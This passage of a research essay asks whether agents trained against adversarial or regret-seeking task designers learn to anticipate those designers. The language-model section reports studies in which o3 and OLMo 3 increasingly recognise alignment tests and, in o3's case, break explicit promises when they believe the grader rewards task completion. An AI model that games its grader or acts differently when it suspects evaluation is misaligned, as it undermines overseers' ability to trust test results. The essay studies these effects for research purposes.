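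The contrast is this clean partly because of the set-up. Players without memory were told not to write files, while the others were invited to, and the language models that rated the players worked at least partly from those notes. The players' models of their opponents were also not very accurate. Of the 56 labels that players gave their opponents, 31 pointed in the right direction, about what chance would produce. Players did use stronger language about opponents who actually played less typically, with a correlation of 0.36. The experiment supports the claim that a language model needs a record of earlier rounds to build a model of a particular opponent, but it gives only weak evidence that these opponent models were useful.

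### Language models and the source of their tasks

Unlike a maze-runner, a language model begins reinforcement learning with some knowledge of examinations, the people who write them and graders, because the text it first learns from describes them. Its training also differs in that the process that picks the tasks is often separate from the *grader*, the program or model that scores the answers. Most of the evidence concerns the grader, and only some concerns why someone set the task.

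In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stage of training for the reasoning model o3 that came before any safety training and used tasks meant to improve the model's abilities. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, by analogy with a player in a tabletop role-playing game who uses knowledge their character could not have. They looked for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

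On alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, the share of responses in which the model explicitly recognised such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On evaluations of ability, that share stayed at zero. The training included no alignment environments, so the model could not have learned to recognise these tests by practising on them. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation.

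Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The increase also depended on incentives. In one evaluation, the model is told that scoring above a threshold will prevent its release. During training, the model wrote more about being evaluated in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would prevent release. When asked directly, the model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have changed the model's inclination more than its ability, which fits the view that it already had the relevant concepts.

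A model might write about a grader without acting on that reasoning, or be influenced by a grader it never mentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore test behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is explicit anticipation with the grader in place of the designer, and their test resembles the overwriting test for a stored prior.

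The researchers took an early and a late version of o3 from the same reinforcement learning run, again without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

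| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. In separate tests of coding style, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the effect changed comparatively little. So this training specifically increased the influence of beliefs about the grader.

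The result does not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference, but one failed replication cannot identify the cause.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit suited to one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, whereas working out what a grader rewards can earn reward on every kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

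A much simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose that each of eight rounds of practice doubles the weight of every strategy that earns the reward. Each task-specific habit starts with a weight of 100. The strategy of pleasing the grader starts with a weight of 1 and, we assume, carries over perfectly from task to task. If all eight rounds use one kind of task, both weights double eight times and the habit stays 100 times ahead. If each round uses a different kind of task, each habit doubles once, to 200, while the strategy of pleasing the grader doubles eight times, to 256. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely reasoning about reward is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate.

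*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows, for a policy stored as a simple table and trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, that a trait the reward ignores becomes more common if it tends to accompany good answers and rarer if it tends to accompany bad ones. But if no answer displays the trait, training cannot change its frequency. This is an important obstacle to applying the results to maze-runners. Some of a language model's first attempts will mention a grader by chance, and training can then reinforce those mentions. A maze-runner's first attempts are close to random movements, which contain nothing similar to reinforce. It would have to build a model of the designer out of simpler features, each of which would need to earn reward by itself.

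In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) looked for the origin of such reasoning by following OLMo 3 through its whole training, using 444 prompts that mostly ask for something harmful. At the end of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, about 1.2% of its chains of thought mentioned that the prompt might be a test. OLMo 3 then learned to imitate answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1. Among the safety prompts that Bharadwaj and Kirk checked, 21% of those answers mentioned a test, and OLMo 3 began to do so much more often. The next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, made such mentions less common. Reinforcement learning then increased them by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

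In this model, pretraining provided little more than the raw material. Most of the habit came from imitation, and reinforcement learning amplified it. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed less than the o3 results alone might suggest, although Olmo was trained differently from the leading companies' models.

For the encoding claim, these results mainly show that a policy can come to reason about where its tasks come from, and act on its conclusions, without any designer searching for its weaknesses. Finding such reasoning in a policy therefore would not show that an adversarial designer had caused it. None of these models went through minimax-regret training, and a model can benefit more easily from reasoning about a grader than about a designer, because the grader's criteria directly determine the reward. Reasoning about the designer helps only if the designer's reasons reveal something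 about the task that the model cannot otherwise see.

Minimax-regret training could make a language model more or less likely to reason about its grader. If the model guessed wrongly about the grader, it would earn less than the achievable reward, and a regret-seeking designer would supply more tasks of that kind until guessing substantially reduced the model's reward. But if its guesses were right, its regret would be low and the designer would have no reason to supply tasks that discourage guessing. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning in general cannot penalise a reward-seeking policy that correctly anticipates the grader. Experiments could test what happens under minimax-regret training, since systems like SPADE, described in the first section, already let a language model practise on environments that score high on a form of regret.

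### Policies written as code

It is hard to tell from a network's weights whether they represent a designer. A policy in the form of a program is easier to check. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use the language model GPT-5.2 to write both policies and environments in Python. The tasks are mazes with keys and locked doors, movement around obstacles on a plane, and city driving. Each round goes as follows:

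1. The policy writer proposes several changes to an existing policy, and the program keeps the version that does best on the newest environment.
2. The program tests every policy so far on every environment so far and records the success rates.
3. A solver calculates how often to use each policy so that the lowest success rate on any environment is as high as possible.
4. The environment writer proposes several changes to the newest environment, and the program keeps the version on which this mixture of policies does worst.

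The environment writer is therefore a hostile designer, not a regret-seeking one. To stop it from producing impossible tasks, the researchers make it use fixed functions that check whether a solution exists.

The paper describes the best policies instead of printing them, because the programs are too long to go through line by line. The descriptions mention neither a designer nor any attempt to predict the next environment. The best maze policy searches for the shortest route through the possible combinations of position, direction, key held and open doors. It takes the first step of that route and searches again. The policy for moving in a two-dimensional plane also plans a route and checks each movement for collisions. The driving policy consists of rules for traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars.

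The driving policy reflects the designer's choices. Over the rounds, the environment writer added parked cars that narrow the lane, and the best policy has a detailed routine for passing a parked car when there is no oncoming traffic. In one environment, according to Sygkounas and colleagues, the language model put a red car next to the road specifically to confuse the policy. The designer's choices helped to produce the routine for passing a car, but the routine is a broad competence that would work the same way whatever the reason the car was there.

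The prompts partly explain why the policies contain nothing more. They give the policy writer the current policy, its score and a description of what the agent observes, but they do not mention that an adversary writes the environments. For the mazes and the movement task, they also forbid randomness and global variables, so the code has no permitted way to keep a record of earlier levels. The environment writer gets the weights of the mixture and, at least in two of the tasks, the policies. GPT-5.2 was surely trained on text about adversarial testing, but a maze policy that it writes under these rules, much like an ordinary maze-runner, faces a level that is already in place, with no memory of earlier ones and no information about who made it.

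Only the mixing weights from step 3 reflect the whole set of environments. The solver computes them from the table of success rates and stores them outside the policies. They matter only if no single policy is good everywhere. In the mazes, where the agent sees the whole grid, the newest policy and the mixture both succeeded every time on three standard tests. In driving, where the car sees only part of its surroundings, the newest policy scored 0.62 in an unfamiliar town and the mixture scored 0.71, though these averages come from only two runs of the whole procedure.

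## How experiments could separate competence from anticipation

Researchers cannot read a trained network the way they can read the Python policies of Sygkounas and colleagues, so they need experiments to find out what it relies on. Broad competence and explicit anticipation would produce different results only where levels look alike or where a researcher alters the network's internals.

### Predictions for five tests

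| Test | Prediction if the policy relies on competence | Prediction if it relies on anticipation | What the second result would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try levels the worst-case designer would never choose | Good play wherever the agent can see what it needs, because the skill does not depend on who built the level | The same on clear levels, but choices that suit the designer's favourites on ambiguous ones | A stored prior or a habit |
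| Train another policy with a different designer on the same levels | The same actions, apart from chance differences | Different choices on ambiguous levels, because the frequencies differ | A stored prior or a habit |
| Watch the order in which the agent searches for a hidden goal | An order set by the layout, such as following the right-hand wall | An order that changes with the designer's frequencies | A stored prior or a habit |
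| Probe the network for the designer's frequencies | No better than on a control network, because the policy has no use for them | An accurate reading, because the policy uses them | A stored prior, if the policy acts on it |
| Overwrite what the probe finds | No systematic change in behaviour | Shifts on ambiguous levels that match Bayes' rule | A stored prior |

Showing a behavioural match requires none of these tests. A probe could also reveal a selection rule if its reading changed in the jammed-door test described earlier. None of the tests can establish an agent model, because none changes the designer's aim.

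Each test has its own confounds. A policy may fail on a level the designer never chose only because it hasn't practiced on levels like it. Those levels can also be hard to identify, because designers in complex environments rely on rough estimates of regret, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes. Training may therefore have included many levels that an ideal designer would have avoided.

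Different designers also provide different amounts of practice. Networks trained with the same designer can differ by chance, so the comparison needs several networks for each designer.

The order in which an agent searches can mislead an observer about where the designer tends to put the goal. Suppose a corridor ends in a junction with a short arm of 5 steps and a long arm of 15, and the goal is out of sight at the end of one arm. Searching the long arm by mistake wastes 30 steps, while searching the short arm by mistake wastes 10. By the same calculation as for the fruit, the minimax-regret policy tries the short arm first three times in four, while the designer puts the goal in the long arm three times in four. An observer who assumed that the agent looks first where it expects the goal would therefore get the designer's habits backwards. Even an agent that knew those habits would have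 no reason to prefer either order, since both waste 7.5 steps on average. A better test would train policies on fixed, uneven mixes of goal positions. If the goal is in the long arm 90% of the time, searching that arm first wastes 3 steps on average, compared with 9 for searching the short arm first.

A more basic problem with probes is that researchers fit them to examples in which the quantity of interest varies, but the designer's overall frequencies are the same in every example because a finished network has only one training history. Even a successful probe may pick up information that the policy never uses. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which probes language-model agents for signs that they will soon need to save or recall information, therefore presents its results as predictive rather than causal. Overwriting the information tests whether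 the policy uses it, but any large change to a network's activations can disrupt behaviour, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

### Practice that stops too early

Beukman and colleagues tested how an agent performs on levels that a regret-seeking designer neglects, giving the designer exact regret values. In their simplest environment, the agent sees one observation and takes one action. When every level had its own observation, regret-based training brought regret to zero on all levels. When pairs of levels shared an observation, the designer soon chose only the two levels with the most regret, and the agent failed to reach the lowest possible regret on the rest.

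Their algorithm, ReMiDi, is a practical version of the series of games described earlier. It runs regret-based replay for a fixed time, then starts a new list of levels and rejects any level that would look the same to the agent as one on an earlier list. To preserve what the agent has already learned, it updates the policy only on the parts of a run that earlier levels could not have produced. ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on every level in the simple environment.

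The difference also appeared in larger tasks. When the designer could build T-mazes, ordinary replay trained its agents almost entirely on T-mazes, and those agents did badly on standard test mazes. ReMiDi's agents did better because they went on to train on ordinary mazes. In the game with 64 levers, some levels show the agent which lever is correct. On those levels, ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever. Agents trained by ordinary replay did not learn to do this because nearly all their training levels hid the answer.

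The last experiments used simulated robots. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while disturbances altered its movements. On others, it had to guess an arbitrary action and received a large reward or penalty. The designers chose mostly guessing levels, where the regret is irreducible. The table gives the average return for walking without disturbances, over ten training runs.

| Robot | Regret-based replay | Hostile designer | ReMiDi |
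|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The failures of ordinary replay are not evidence of competence or anticipation. An agent that ignores a visible answer is not broadly competent, and a stored prior would not explain the mistake, because an agent that expected the answer to be hidden would still use it when it appeared. The simplest explanation is that the agent lacked practice, which ReMiDi's later rounds provide. Such failures may be uncommon in ordinary maze training. Beukman and colleagues built their environments to have high irreducible regret, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are imperfect.

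One of their results does favour competence. In another maze experiment, the designer could blank out the agent's observations, and agents trained with ordinary replay spent almost all their training on levels with blank observations. They still solved many of the test mazes, where they could see. They had therefore learned something that worked far outside the levels they mostly trained on, although the few training levels with normal observations may have helped.

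### When two goals come apart

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, like the mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing.

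One of their theorems shows how much a policy can lose in use when training neglects rare levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops when the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that always pursues the wrong goal, because that policy loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If a share $\beta$ of the levels it later faces are distinguishing, and it loses more than $C$ on each of those, its average loss is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.72 in use.

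As shown earlier, an agent with near-minimax regret loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels if it sees the whole level. If the designer falls slightly short of finding the worst levels, the bound loosens in proportion to the shortfall. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound must also include irreducible regret, so it is weakest on the ambiguous levels where anticipation could matter.

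The corner maze described earlier was one of three tasks, and the contrast with random levels was not the same in each.

| Task | Wrong goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which random selection works | Regret-based designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All work at 1% |
| Cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Some work at lower shares |
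| Keys that open chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL works at every positive share tested with exact regret, but does worse than random selection with estimated regret |

Regret-based designers chose distinguishing levels more often than random selection did, except in the key task when they had to estimate regret. Most levels in that task have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent with the wrong goal wastes time collecting unneeded keys. The estimate relied on the agent's best past return on the level, as Maximum Monte Carlo does. With so few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimate missed much of the regret.

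Keeping to the true goal is evidence of competence, because the mouse sees the whole maze and a record of the designer's choices would not improve its route. But some agents were more competent than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training set-up with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Agents trained by weaker methods, or with fewer distinguishing levels, coped with fewer positions.

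### Go programs that beat only the attackers they know

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human, but researchers trained an attacking program that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences.

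KataGo's developer had already started a small fraction of its practice games from ring positions, most of them picked by hand. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 65% of games against it. Another attacker used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games against a KataGo that searched fewer positions per move.

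Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender lost a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games. When the defender searched eight times as many positions per move, the attacker won 4%. For the third defence, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

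Patchy competence would produce the same results as learning to anticipate particular opponents. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about these experiments, KataGo's developer explains that there are an enormous number of different ring positions and that they seldom arise when the program plays itself. What it learns from other fights carries over poorly, so it has many separate weaknesses, and each attacker finds one or two. On this explanation, practice against an attacker fixes the weaknesses that attacker exploited and leaves others open, and the defender needs no internal model of the attacker.

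The failures are also some evidence against the richer kinds of anticipation. Most of the new attackers still won by capturing rings, so a defender that represented the earlier attackers' aim should have been more careful with rings of every kind. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature of the board that amateurs learn easily.

Later work shows that a program can become more robust to an attacker without training against it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that mixes standard layers with transformer layers, which combine information from the whole board. They trained this network and a standard one on a million games between strong human players. In tests on 24 games by the original attacker, the probability of a successful attack was 70% for the standard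 network and 24% for the mixed one. Neither network had trained against the attacker, so the improvement must come from evaluating the board better. However, a new attacker trained against the mixed network might succeed much more often.

Narrow robustness also appears in games other than Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained with several competitive methods to play the fighting game Street Fighter. Almost all were harder to exploit than a policy trained as a single player, but a program trained to exploit them learned to beat every one more than half the time.

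All these studies measured wins and losses, which cannot rule out that the defender has a stored record of past attackers. One could test for such a record by showing a defender the same ring of stones on two boards, one where the other stones resemble a known attacker's play and one where they do not. If the best reply is the same on both boards but the defender finds it only on the board that resembles the attacker's play, that would be evidence of anticipation.

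### What probes have found in other agents

No one appears to have published a probe study, or any other interpretability study, of a policy trained by regret-based design. The closest is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which examines a network trained on random mazes with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes ignores it and goes to that corner. The study finds parts of the network that track the cheese's position, and also considers networks trained with the cheese in other regions, which resembles the test of using different designers on the same levels. But a network could learn to go to the corner without storing how often the cheese was there.

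*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) is a useful model for a probe study. Its agent prepares soup with a partner in a simulated kitchen and can tell the partner to prepare ingredients or to serve. Partners differ in how fast they do each job. The agent has a memory, but its reward depends only on the soup, so nothing directly trains it to represent the partner.

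The researchers fitted probes to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline fitted to random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent worked with the partner and was highest for agents trained with many different partners. It was much lower for agents that trained with many partners but could not choose their jobs. This fits the conditions in the previous section, since a maze-runner also cannot influence its designer during an episode.

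The same experiment shows why a probe needs control networks. Probe accuracy also rose for agents trained with only one partner, even though these agents had no reason to learn how partners differ. A fast partner changes what the agent sees, and any memory may retain traces of those observations. Agents trained with many partners had better probe results than these controls and also assigned the jobs more sensibly, so it is more plausible that they learned a model of their partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest that future work transplant memories between agents, which would test more directly whether the agent uses the information.

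Two other papers describe methods that these experiments could use. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to alter the plans of a box-pushing agent and compares the effects with those of randomly initialised probes. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares agents' internal states with exact Bayesian beliefs and finds that the two are more alike when the agents also learn to predict. A study of regret-trained policies should therefore avoid adding a prediction objective, because it could create the beliefs the study is meant to detect.

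### An experiment with the apple and the banana

The fruit task that Jiang and colleagues ran cannot reveal a stored prior, because the agent sees no evidence about the fruit and the better choice kept changing during training. A modified version, proposed here, would avoid both problems. Each episode has three steps:

1. The agent enters a room and sees a wallpaper pattern, which then disappears.
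2. The agent sees the banana's prize, which is 3, 10 or 30, and a sign that names one fruit as the right one. The sign shows its own accuracy, which the program draws evenly between 50% and 100%. The apple's prize is always 3.
3. The agent eats one fruit, and the episode ends.

For each of 400 ordinary wallpaper patterns, the researchers randomly choose how often the apple is right, between 5% and 95% of the time. Another 20 patterns belong to a regret-seeking designer, which decides which fruit is right but doesn't control the pattern, the prize or the sign. During training, choosing the banana in the designer's rooms always earns a reward of 10. The prize appears only after the wallpaper has gone, so the agent has to remember either the pattern or something it has learned about the pattern.

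Let $q$ be the chance that the apple is right in a room, $r$ the accuracy of a sign that names the apple, and $B$ the banana's prize. By Bayes' rule, eating the apple is better when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}>\frac{B}{3}.$$

Suppose the policy eats the apple only when a sign names it with an accuracy above $r$. If the apple is right, the policy misses it with probability $r^2$, and if the banana is right, it wrongly eats the apple with probability $(1-r)^2$. In the designer's rooms, its largest regret is smallest when

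$$3r^2=10(1-r)^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx0.65.$$

Substituting this $r$ into Bayes' rule shows that the designer makes the apple right about 65% of the time as well. Unlike in the original task, the designer's mix now has only one best reply, except at a single accuracy where replies tie. A small change in the mix moves the switching point only slightly. If the designer's frequencies still fluctuate, the researchers can hold them at 65% for the last part of training.

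The test raises the banana's prize to 30 in the designer's rooms without training the policy further. The policy's new switching point depends on what it has learned.

| Accuracy above which the policy trusts a sign for the apple | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 65% | It repeats the habit it learned when the banana paid 10 |
| 76% | It plays as if a worst-case designer had already adjusted to the new prize |
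| 85% | It combines the new prize with a stored frequency of 65% |
| 91% | It treats the two fruits as equally likely |

The researchers would first have to check that the network can transfer frequencies to new prizes. They can withhold the prize of 30 from 100 of the ordinary patterns during training, then test the network on those patterns with that prize. If it fails, its behaviour in the designer's rooms can't show whether it anticipates the designer.

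A switching point of 85% would be good evidence of a stored prior, and the probe could then confirm it. The researchers would fit the probe to the network's memory just after the wallpaper disappears, using 300 of the ordinary patterns, and check it on the other 100. Because they assigned the frequencies at random, the probe could not predict frequencies for new patterns if the memory held only the pattern's identity. In the designer's rooms, the probe should read about 65%. Overwriting this with 50% should move the switching point from 65% to 77% when the banana pays 10, and from 85% to 91% when it pays 30. Changes of the same size in random directions should not produce these shifts.

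A result of 76% would best fit the literal claim that the policy encodes what a worst-case designer would choose. This result is the least likely, because the designer never faces the prize of 30 in training, so the policy is never rewarded for predicting how the designer would respond to it.

A second group of networks should train on recordings of the levels the designer chose for the first group. These networks would see each level as often as the first group did, but the designer's choices would not respond to their mistakes. If both groups behave alike, the designer's responsiveness had no visible effect on behavior beyond changing how often each level appeared. This is the likely result, because the networks' memory does not last from one episode to the next.

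The ordinary rooms give the network a reason to store frequencies, and a maze-runner may have no such reason. An 85% result would therefore show that a network can store a designer's frequencies like any others, but not that maze training makes it do so. Repeating the experiment with fewer ordinary rooms would show how much the result depends on them. With very few, however, the researchers could no longer fit the probe and would have to rely on the switching point alone.
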